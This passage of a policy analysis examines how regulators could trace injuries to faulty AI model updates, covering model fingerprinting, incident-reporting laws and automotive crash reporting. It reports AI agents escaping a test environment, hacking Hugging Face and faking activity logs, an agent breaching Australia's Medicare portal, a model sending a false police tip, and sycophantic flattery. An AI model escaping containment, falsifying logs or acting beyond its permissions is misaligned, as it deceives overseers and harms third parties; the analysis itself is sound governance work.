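An agency with the right powers can ask the product maker which model it uses. Researchers and consumer groups have to infer the model from the product's answers, a technique called fingerprinting.

In *AdaptPrint*, Li, Zhang and Meng (2026) first ask the product a question in its own field, because a medical program, for example, may refuse to discuss anything else. They put the same question to 27 known models and compare the answers. They also give each known model the first half of the product's answer and check which model's continuation is most like the original. Finally, they ask a follow-up question and compare those answers too.

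To test the method, they hid 12 of the models behind 18 sets of product instructions, two of them for medical diagnosis. It ranked the right model first 80.6% of the time and in the top five 92.1% of the time. Identifying the model behind a product cost about four cents.

That is accurate enough to suggest whom to question, but the method's first choice was wrong one time in five. The method named the original model first in 8 of 12 trials with two fine-tuned versions of a Llama model, one of them medical. It is also less reliable when a product sends different requests to different models. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey of such methods, lists other things that can disturb the result, including random settings, safety filters, the product's instructions and changes in the model over time.

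Fingerprinting also identifies the model a product uses today, which may not be the one it used on the day of the injury. The test mostly involved telling different models apart, but someone investigating a faulty update has to tell apart two releases of the same model, which is harder.

Other methods check whether a service really runs the model it advertises. This matters for attribution because product makers sometimes buy access through resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found a reseller that charged the official price for GPT-5 but returned answers that matched GLM-4-9B, a cheap open model. A product maker who used it would have recorded the wrong model in good faith, and an investigator who trusted that record would have blamed OpenAI for another company's mistakes.

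Some of these checks are cheap and fairly accurate:

- *KBF* (2026) compares what a suspect service knows with what the official service knows. It caught all 155 substitutions in its tests and raised no false alarm in 16 honest comparisons. The method needs an official service to compare with, so it won't work after the developer retires the model.
- *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for a service that sends only some requests to a different model. When the share was 10%, an audit of 200 requests caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The false-alarm rate was no higher than 6.9% on any of 26 honest services.

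Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask a service for random numbers or strings instead. Models are bad at producing random output, and each departs from randomness in its own way. They also compared pairs of providers that offered the same model and found detectable differences in 14 of 15 pairs, because of how the providers had compressed the model or set up their software. Two companies can therefore get measurably different answers from the same model. An investigator who overlooks this might accuse an honest provider of substitution, or test a model on one cloud service and wrongly clear it on another.

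A dishonest provider could also prepare for the test. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier work in which researchers trained a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint.

### When different models make the same mistake

Products that fail in the same way may not share a model, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, the agreement rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picking.

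Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies, so the problem could get worse as models improve.

This makes a shared mistake weaker evidence of a shared model. Suppose two products built on the same model give the same wrong answer 95% of the time when both are wrong. If products built on different models agreed only at the chance rate of 33%, a matching mistake would be about 2.9 times as likely with a shared model as without one. At the observed rate of 60%, it is only about 1.6 times as likely.

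A near-perfect match between two models' wrong answers might be more informative than a partial one. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, and they knew of no publicly stated link between the two. An agency that saw such a match would have good reason to ask both companies about it.

The same thing happens in medicine. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven AI systems 32 difficult patient cases, most of them with X-rays or other images. All seven failed the same 11 cases. On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most systems chose the same wrong option, and on one hip X-ray all seven missed the same second fracture. If seven hospitals each reported missing that fracture as a failure of a different product, an analyst might well suspect a common supplier.

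The doctors picked cases meant to trip up AI, which may explain part of the agreement. Sharma and colleagues also report that pairs of systems agreed on whether they passed or failed a case 74.4% of the time, compared with the 66.8% expected if their failures were independent. The difference is real but much smaller than one would expect from the shared failures.

Whether agreement between models is suspicious depends on how much agreement one would expect without a common cause. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that conclusions can change drastically with the choice of this baseline. For example, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It suggests overlapping training data as one possible reason. But when something surprising happens, any sensible forecasters will be wrong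 in the same direction, so some of that correlation would probably appear among people too.

Shared errors can also make a replay test misleading. If an investigator replaces the hospital program's model with a competitor's and gets the same wrong dose, they may blame the product's instructions when the cause is a weakness both models share. The reporting ratio may not reveal shared errors either. If every model invents allergies at the same rate, the ratio is 1, even if that rate is high.

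Timing is better evidence than resemblance, because a weakness shared by many models would normally exist both before and after any one company's update.

### What outsiders could see of OpenAI's update

OpenAI was able to monitor its sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 more closely than any agency could have. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed ChatGPT's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

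ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so OpenAI could collect a lot of feedback in a weekend. OpenAI also knew what it had changed in training. One change rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this change and others weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

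An outsider could have noticed the flattery from a few conversations. To show that the new version caused it, they would have needed similar conversations from before and after the update, and OpenAI hadn't announced when the update happened. The emergency repair would have made the comparison harder. Answers from Saturday came from the new model with its original instructions. By Monday the instructions had changed and the old model was gradually returning, so two answers from the same day could have come from different versions. By Wednesday the faulty version was gone.

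An agency that read its first complaint a week later could have collected people's saved chats as good evidence of harm. But it would have needed OpenAI to run the withdrawn version again to test what caused the harm. A company that used GPT-4o through the API might have had no evidence, since OpenAI describes the change as an update to ChatGPT.

### Anthropic's three serving faults

Anthropic took much longer over the faults that affected Claude in August and September 2025, although it ran the servers itself. An unofficial condensed copy of its account, McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), allows a fairly full timeline:

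| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 August | About 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 begin going to the wrong servers |
| 25–26 August | Two more faults begin |
| 29 August | A routine change in how Anthropic spreads its traffic makes the first fault worse, and complaints rise sharply |
| 31 August | In the worst hour, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests go to the wrong servers |
| 2–4 September | Anthropic makes the first repairs |
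| 9 September | Anthropic tells the public about two of the faults |
| 17 September | Anthropic publishes its full account |

Anthropic first explained the problem publicly 35 days after the first fault began, and thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it find the bugs. Its own tests had missed the decline, partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes", the company said in a passage quoted by the software developer Willison (2025). Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody at first connected them with that day's traffic change.

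A product maker could have checked whether the trained model was at fault by sending the same requests to Claude through two suppliers. Amazon also sells access to Claude, and at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests there went to the wrong servers. On Google's cloud service, the share was below 0.0004%. A company that got poor answers from Anthropic's API on 31 August and good ones from Amazon would have had strong evidence that the servers were at fault rather than the trained model.

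Three weeks earlier, when 0.8% of requests went to the wrong server, the same comparison would probably have failed. A nightly test of 100 requests had only a 55% chance of including even one misrouted request, and a single odd answer looks like ordinary variation. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a conversation reached a wrong server, later messages tended to go there too, so one user could have had repeated problems while another saw none. This also makes the simple replay calculation less reliable, because runs that keep returning to the same server are not independent.

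Another fault was easier to recognise because it occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or caused obvious mistakes in computer code. A product maker who kept its outputs could have searched them for those characters and dated the start of the fault to 25 August. An agency that collected these results from several companies would have seen the same date in all of them, and could have noticed that products using Claude through Amazon or Google did not have the problem.

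Even Anthropic struggled to pin down the last fault. An error in the software that prepares Claude to run on Google's chips sometimes removed the most likely next word from consideration. The same request could work once and fail the next time, and the error's behaviour depended on which operations ran beforehand and whether engineers had turned on their debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed that the fault affected Haiku 3.5. It couldn't reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there anyway, as a precaution. An agency that insisted on reproducing a fault before asking for a repair would have required more proof than Anthropic did before acting on Sonnet 4.

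## Must the model developer tell a regulator?

Anthropic chose to publish the dates, scale and causes of its 2025 serving faults. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the developers of the largest models to report some incidents to a government. But if a faulty update injured one hospital patient, probably only the EU's law would require the developer to report it.

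### What counts as an incident

The three state laws cover "frontier models", general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They use almost the same definition of a reportable event, which they call a "critical safety incident". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, lists four kinds:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains access to the model's weights without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
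2. A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of the model causes death or injury.
4. The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A model that gave 500 patients dangerous doses would far exceed the 50-person threshold but still fall outside the definition, because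 a dosing mistake is none of these things.

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, uses a much lower threshold. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes its definition of a "serious incident", which includes any malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death or to serious harm to a person's health, so one seriously injured patient is enough. The definition also covers serious disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

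Two articles of the Act use this definition. Article 55 applies to developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 73 applies to companies that sell high-risk AI systems, which usually means the product maker.

| Law | Trigger | Who reports to whom | Deadline | In force |
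|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Model developer to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | Model developer to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that it happened | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incident | Model developer to the state emergency agency and the attorney general | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that it happened | January 2027 |
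| EU Article 55 | Serious incident | Model developer to the EU's AI Office and, "as appropriate", national authorities | "Without undue delay" | August 2025 |
| EU Article 73 | Serious incident | Usually the product maker to a national authority | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | In practice, December 2027 or August 2028 |

The reporting duties would not cover many models that hospitals use. Whisper, the transcription model that added invented text to transcripts of people's speech, is almost certainly far below either threshold. California encourages developers to report critical safety incidents that involve smaller models, but doesn't require them to.

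### When the duties begin

California's law is the only one of the three state laws already in force. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on 27 March 2026. The final version is closer to California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Sidhu and colleagues, an earlier version tied incidents to much larger harms, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries. According to Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July, and developers there must also report incidents from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that Illinois developers have another year before they must publish a safety framework.

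In the EU, Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission, which runs the AI Office, has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The EU's 2026 amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Article 73 depends on these rules to establish which systems are high-risk, so it has almost nothing to apply to until they take effect.

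### When the clock starts

When a reporting deadline starts matters as much as how long it is. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives a developer 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has happened. California gives 15 days from "discovering" the incident, which a developer might take to mean confirming it.

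Suppose a developer receives convincing evidence of an incident on 1 March and finishes checking it on 22 March. Its report to New York would be due by 4 March. If California accepted 22 March as the date of discovery, the report to California would be due on 6 April, more than a month later. But California could argue that the developer discovered the incident on 1 March, which would make the report due on 16 March.

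All three states have a faster rule for emergencies. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. For an incident in a hospital, that could be a health regulator. But the rule covers only harms that meet the definition of a critical safety incident.

Article 55 sets no fixed deadline for reporting, but the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that developers can follow to show compliance with the Act, does. A company that has signed its safety chapter, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have, must send a first report within 15 days of learning that its model was involved in serious harm to someone's health. The limit is 10 days for a death, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The company must then send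 updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

### What the states would receive

A developer's report to a state contains little that would help anyone trace a fault. SB 53 requires California's reporting form to cover the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it arose from the developer's internal use of the model. New York and Illinois require the same information. None of the three states requires the model version, the product or the name of its maker. A state could add these questions to its form, but these laws don't require it to.

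The code of practice is much better in this respect. Its signatories have to identify the model, describe the chain of events, and analyse the root cause, including the outputs that contributed to the harm. They also have to report related patterns they found while monitoring the model, which can include near misses. If a model injured one patient and nearly injured 20 others, a good report would cover all 21 cases.

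The states can pass reports on but don't have to. California's emergency office and attorney general may send them to the federal government or to "appropriate state agencies", after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has almost the same wording. New York's law leaves the decision to the office's discretion and mentions the need to coordinate with other agencies as one consideration. The FDA or a state health department could therefore receive a report but has no right to one.

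The public will see even less. Reports to California are exempt from the state's public records law, according to the text published by Counsel Stack, and the emergency office will publish only an annual summary with anonymised totals. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first summary as due on 1 January 2027. New York's first summary will follow in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

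Totals like these can be hard to interpret because one entry may describe a single person and another a large group. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of a public AI incident database for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The search found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but those 12 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. If a state published only the total of 12 incidents, a health regulator would learn very little about how many people had been affected.

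### California's first test

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow of California's emergency office told lawmakers on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office added that the law isn't meant to require a report for every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

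That conclusion is defensible under the wording of the law. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. The deception trigger is harder to rule out. An independent investigation found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which could count as deceiving the developer. But this trigger also requires evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the law doesn't specify how to measure that.

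The state therefore learned about the incident from the company's disclosure. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. A lack of reports doesn't show whether companies are complying, because a company would file nothing if it had no incidents or if it hid them.

California's legislators had a sensible reason for the narrow definition, since they wanted early warning of disasters from the most advanced models without burdening smaller companies. If developers had to report every harmful answer, an emergency office could receive thousands of reports about matters it has no expertise in, such as drug doses. The FDA already receives reports about faulty medical products from product makers and hospitals, and a second set might add mostly paperwork. But product makers and hospitals may know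 nothing about a change to the model, so the developer could add information that duplicates little of what they report.

In *Trust but Verify*, a report on how to carry out SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend the law as a first step that will produce evidence for later policy. But they list getting the government enough information about serious incidents among California's remaining tasks.

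### One faulty update in five hospital products

An invented case helps show how the laws differ. Five companies sell hospitals software that suggests drug doses, and all five products use the same very large model through an API. The developer updates the model, and the new version sometimes reads micrograms as milligrams. Doctors catch most of the errors, but one patient gets an overdose and needs intensive care. Suppose all the laws are in force and the products are medical devices.

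| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer updates the model |
| 10 | The patient gets the overdose |
| 12 | The hospital tells the product maker |
| 40 | The product maker finishes its tests and sends the developer strong evidence that the update was at fault |

In California, New York and Illinois, the developer almost certainly doesn't have to report the failure. Nobody stole the weights, the model didn't deceive its developer, and a misread unit isn't one of the listed catastrophic risks.

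The only trigger that might apply is a loss of control that causes injury, because none of the three laws defines "loss of control". A lawyer for the patient could argue that a model is out of control when it ignores the units in a prescription, but this model was answering an ordinary request from an authorised user. If every unwanted answer that hurt someone counted as a loss of control, the trigger would cover any injury a model caused, and the law's high threshold for catastrophic risk would make little sense.

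Even if 60 patients were hurt, the result wouldn't obviously change, because misreading a unit still wouldn't be the kind of conduct the law covers. If a state amended its law to include medical errors but kept the 50-person threshold, it would have to decide whether 12 injuries at each of five hospitals counted as one incident or five. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem how to count the harm one model causes across many separate deployments.

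The hospital could report the overdose itself. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a confidential portal that accepts reports from both developers and the public. But the law requires the office to review only developers' reports, and the office would probably set the hospital's report aside as outside the law's scope.

A health regulator would still learn of the injury through device law. In the United States, the product maker would have until day 42 to report it to the FDA, and the other four makers would have to report their own errors if a repeat would be likely to cause serious harm. The FDA could receive five reports about five products, and nothing on the form would connect them.

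**Article 55** requires the developer to report in this case, because a patient has suffered serious harm to their health and the model at least indirectly caused it. If the developer follows the code of practice, its first report is due to the AI Office on day 55. The Act adds national authorities only "as appropriate", so the health regulator might not receive a copy.

**Article 73** would put the duty to report on the product maker, but for medical devices it covers only breaches of fundamental rights. Injuries must be reported under the EU's medical device law instead. That law gives the product maker 15 days, so the national device authority would hear of the overdose by day 27. It also covers errors that might have caused serious harm, so the other four makers would have to report theirs once they noticed them.

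| Law | Must the model developer report? | Would a health regulator learn of it? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Almost certainly not | Not through this law |
| New York RAISE Act | Almost certainly not | Not through this law |
| Illinois SB 315 | Almost certainly not | Not through this law |
| EU Article 55 | Yes, once it knows of the harm | Only if the developer or the AI Office passes the report on |
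| EU Article 73 | No | Not through this article, but device law would require the product maker to tell it |

In the EU, the device authority would therefore learn on day 27 that a dosing product had injured a patient, and the AI Office would learn four weeks later, on day 55, that an update had made a model misread units. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't require anyone to combine the two sets of reports, or to publish them.

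### A developer can report only what it knows

The developer in the invented case finds out on day 40 because a product maker ran good tests and passed on the results. If the product maker had blamed its own software or quietly switched to another supplier, the developer might never have connected its update with an injury. Article 55 requires developers to keep track of serious incidents, and the code of practice asks them to give product makers and users a way to report problems and to look for incidents in sources such as the news and research papers. These measures help only if someone outside the developer suspects the model.

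Automatic monitoring won't fill the gap. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not monitoring software, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Those were technical failures inside a company that was watching for them. A wrong dose in a hospital would be much harder for the developer to spot, because "5 mg" looks normal to anyone who can't see the prescription.

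Delay also destroys evidence. A developer that keeps inputs and outputs for only 30 days would delete the injured patient's request on day 40, the day it first heard of the problem.

The laws also leave the developer to judge what caused the harm. The states exclude harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute". A developer that blames the product maker's instructions can decide in good faith that it has nothing to report, and no agency would see the evidence behind that decision. The EU's wording is wider, since an indirect contribution is enough, but the developer still has to recognise that its model was involved. These reports can help an agency confirm a fault that the developer already accepts, but they are much less useful when the developer and the product maker blame each other.

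New York's law preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person, company or factor was responsible for the harm. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Governor Hochul went further in her memo when she signed the original Act in December 2025. She wrote that a developer reporting on a model modified by an unrelated company could describe the limits of its own knowledge. The reporting section of the final law doesn't include that statement. Including it would have been useful, because without it a developer that knows little about a modified model may prefer not to report.

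### Would anyone publish the update?

An agency that can't get an incident report might still be able to match an injury to an update if developers published the dates of their updates. The state laws partly require this. A developer has to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, and the report has to include the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

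In the invented case, a public notice dated day 0 would give the FDA a valuable clue. But the developer's own safety framework defines which changes are substantial enough to require a notice, and the laws mainly address catastrophic risk. A small update that changed how the model read units could easily go without a notice, because the developer might honestly underestimate its effect, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic update.

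Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor will check whether the developer has followed its safety framework and the law's publication rules. These checks don't require anyone to test how the model handles prescriptions.

### The EU's route from a hospital product to the model

European health authorities will be able to get information about a model even if its developer never files a report, both before anything goes wrong and during an investigation.

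Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to keep up-to-date documentation and give it to companies that build products on the models. The documentation covers the model's intended tasks, release date and architecture, the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of its training data. Developers who signed the code's transparency chapter also promise to answer a product maker's reasonable request for further information within 14 days. Models with published weights are mostly exempt, unless they carry systemic risk.

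For the five dosing products, this would show which model each one used and roughly what the developer had said about its limits. It probably wouldn't reveal the fault, because the developer didn't know that the new version misread units and so couldn't have documented it. The Act also doesn't clearly require advance notice of every update, although a product maker could look for changes in the documentation.

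Once the high-risk rules apply, the Act will also require the maker of a high-risk product and its suppliers to agree in writing on what information, technical access and other help the supplier will provide. In the United States, a small product maker has to bargain for these terms, and the FDA's proposed master file would be voluntary.

Article 75 is for investigations. In the dosing case, it would work like this:

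1. The device authority investigates one of the products and asks its maker for the records.
2. The maker hands over its own files and the developer's documentation, but these don't explain the error.
3. The authority tries to get the missing information about the model and fails.
4. It sends a reasoned request to the AI Office, explaining what it needs and what it has already tried.
5. The AI Office, which can compel the developer to provide information, sends the authority whatever it considers relevant within 30 days.

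No American agency that regulates medical products has anything like Article 75. It lets a health authority rely on an office that has experts on language models and legal power over the developer, so the authority doesn't need its own. In some circumstances, the Commission can also evaluate a general-purpose model itself, which would allow it to test the old and new versions if the developer still had both.

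The authority can use this procedure only after exhausting its other options, which could take months, and the AI Office decides what is relevant. Its stated purpose is to establish whether the high-risk product complies with the Act. That overlaps with finding out why the product hurt someone, but a product can comply and still cause harm. Most importantly, the authority has to suspect the model before it asks. Five national authorities each investigating one dosing product might each blame that product's maker and never send a request.

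No health authority could have used this route for a medical device yet, because it applies to investigations of high-risk systems, and AI in medical devices won't fall under the high-risk rules until August 2028.

### Who told whom in two incidents from 2026

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

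The government heard about the breach at least 63 days after it happened, counting from the last day of June to the first day of September. The deadlines in the American and European laws are all much shorter, but they start only when the developer learns of an incident. Whether they would have helped therefore depends on when OpenAI found out.

The laws might not have applied anyway. The breach would not meet the injury tests in the three American laws if it harmed nobody physically. The EU's definition would fit better, because exposing health records can breach laws that protect fundamental rights. But the portal was in Australia, and Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, no jurisdiction outside the EU, California and New York had made reporting of AI incidents mandatory. Other Australian laws, such as those on data breaches, may have imposed duties.

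In the second incident, in July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic described a group of such cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October. It said Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and called the impact minimal. The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune.

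The police had the tip from the start, and it was marked as spam. The false information apparently did no damage, so in a narrow sense the system worked. But spam is common, and an officer who saw one bad tip would have had no particular reason to suspect an AI model, let alone know which company ran it. Only Anthropic had the records that could connect the tip to Claude.

A shorter reporting deadline might not have helped either. The two months include the time Anthropic took to notice the tip as well as the time it took to tell the police. If it noticed after 58 days and told them two days later, it would have met even a 72-hour deadline. The American laws wouldn't have required a report anyway, because nobody acted on the false tip and so no one was injured.

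### What the White House accord adds

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

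None of these steps requires the developer to report incidents to an agency. The standards could still include that requirement, and an auditor might notice that the developer was slow to follow up complaints from product makers. But the auditor would be working for the developer, and a voluntary accord gives the FDA no right to see what the auditor finds.

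## How do regulators of cars, aircraft and banks trace a fault in a shared part?

Under most of the AI laws, a developer reports a harm only if it decides that its model contributed. Under American rules for self-driving cars, a company may have to report a crash, whatever caused it, if the automated system was on shortly beforehand. Whether the system was on is much harder to dispute than whether it contributed to the crash.

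### The crash order for automated driving

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) introduced this duty in 2021 through a standing order to named companies. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person watches the road. A crash counts if the system was on during the impact or at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

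| Result of the crash | Automated driving | Driver assistance | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag going off, or a vehicle hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | Report | Report | 5 days |
| A tow truck takes a vehicle away | Report | No report | 5 days |
| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | Report | No report | 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, if the automated car was the only vehicle or hit something | Report | No report | 15th of the next month |

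The five days start when the company has notice of the crash, and a news story or a lawsuit counts as notice even if the company hasn't checked it. That leaves little room to dispute the start date, whereas under California's AI law a developer could argue about when it "discovered" an incident. Fines can reach $27,874 a day for each violation. In 2024, NHTSA agreed to a consent order with Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, whose reports had left out that one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

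The order also covers suppliers, because it treats driving software as vehicle equipment and anyone who develops it as a manufacturer. The companies that have to report therefore include Bosch, Mobileye, Nvidia and Qualcomm as well as Ford. The FDA has no comparable authority over a model developer that makes no medical claims. Since 2025, though, the order has required only one company to report each crash, unless another has materially different information. This reduces duplicate paperwork, but the only report may come from a carmaker that doesn't name the software's developer.

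Crash reports are also vague about versions. The form used from 2023, shown in NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), had separate fields for the system, hardware and software versions. The 2025 order refers to a single "automation feature version", which a company can ask NHTSA to keep out of the public files. In *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Jang (2026) found only three version labels in 648 reports of crashes involving Waymo's robotaxis between June 2025 and April 2026. One of them, "5th Generation ADS Version 10", probably covers many software releases. Waymo itself identified faulty software by date in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), recalling everything older than its driverless release of 7 November 2024.

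The vehicle identification number makes up for much of this, because it identifies the individual car. Waymo owns its cars and knows which software each one is running, so NHTSA can ask Waymo. A rented model has no such number. The nearest equivalent would be a record of the request's time, its identifier and the exact model version, which somebody has to save when the model answers.

Compulsory reports can still be inconsistent or incomplete. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) started with 3,773 filings about automated driving up to August 2026, and was left with 2,668 separate crashes after removing outdated versions, duplicates and crashes outside the study's scope, such as those in car parks. Operators also filled in the form differently. For a car with nobody in it, Waymo gave the driver type as "none" and Cruise gave it as "remote", so a search for "none" found almost only Waymo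 crashes. In at least 237 of the 512 crashes for which the form named a police agency, the written account didn't mention the police.

In 791 crashes only the automated car was towed, compared with 159 in which only the other vehicle was, although the automated car was usually the one standing still. Operators tow any car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight, so an analyst who took a tow as a sign of a serious crash would be misled. Any field in an AI report could similarly come to mean something that outside readers wouldn't expect.

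### What the reports have led to

According to its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, NHTSA uses the reports to choose crashes for further inquiry. It can then inspect cars, demand information or open a defect investigation. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo told the agency the same day, filed the required report five days later and said the child had minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation (NHTSA, 2026).

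A larger Waymo case that year owed little to the order. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 driving systems that could take a car into freeway roadworks at speed. It gives this chronology:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drive past ramp closure signs into roadworks in Phoenix |
| From 20 April | A Waymo safety committee reviews the events and restricts freeway driving until it has mitigations in place |
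| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | The committee restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo decides on a recall |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updates the software on every car |

Waymo's own monitoring seems to have caught the fault, since the chronology doesn't mention a crash and the order covers only crashes. Waymo could act quickly because it owned the cars, the software and the records. It issued a recall 58 days after the first event and had repaired the whole fleet three weeks later.

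Waymo left the part number, supplier and description of the cause blank on the recall form. Elsewhere it explained that the software gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the roadworks, or both. NHTSA didn't need more than that to get the cars repaired, because Waymo is responsible for the whole system. But if Waymo and other robotaxi companies had licensed the same general-purpose model to recognise the cones, the other companies wouldn't have learned from a form filled in like this that their cars might have the same fault.

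The repair doesn't seem to have been enough. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles, and its interim remedy is to keep them off freeways. NHTSA is also examining an earlier repair. In December 2025, Waymo recalled software that let cars set off again before a stopped school bus had turned off its flashing lights (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that most of the violations under investigation came after the update. With software like this, a regulator has to keep collecting reports after the repair, since a car that behaves correctly in tests may still make a mistake at the next lane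 closure.

The order's trigger, that the system was on, wouldn't work as well in a hospital. It is informative about a crash because few cars drive themselves and crashes are hard to miss. If an AI scribe wrote 80% of a hospital's notes, about 80 of every 100 injured patients would have an AI-written note even if the scribe had never harmed anyone. A duty to report all 80 cases would at least stop companies from deciding for themselves that the AI wasn't at fault, but the agency would need error rates for similar patients without AI notes to interpret the reports.

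### How long it took to trace Takata's airbags

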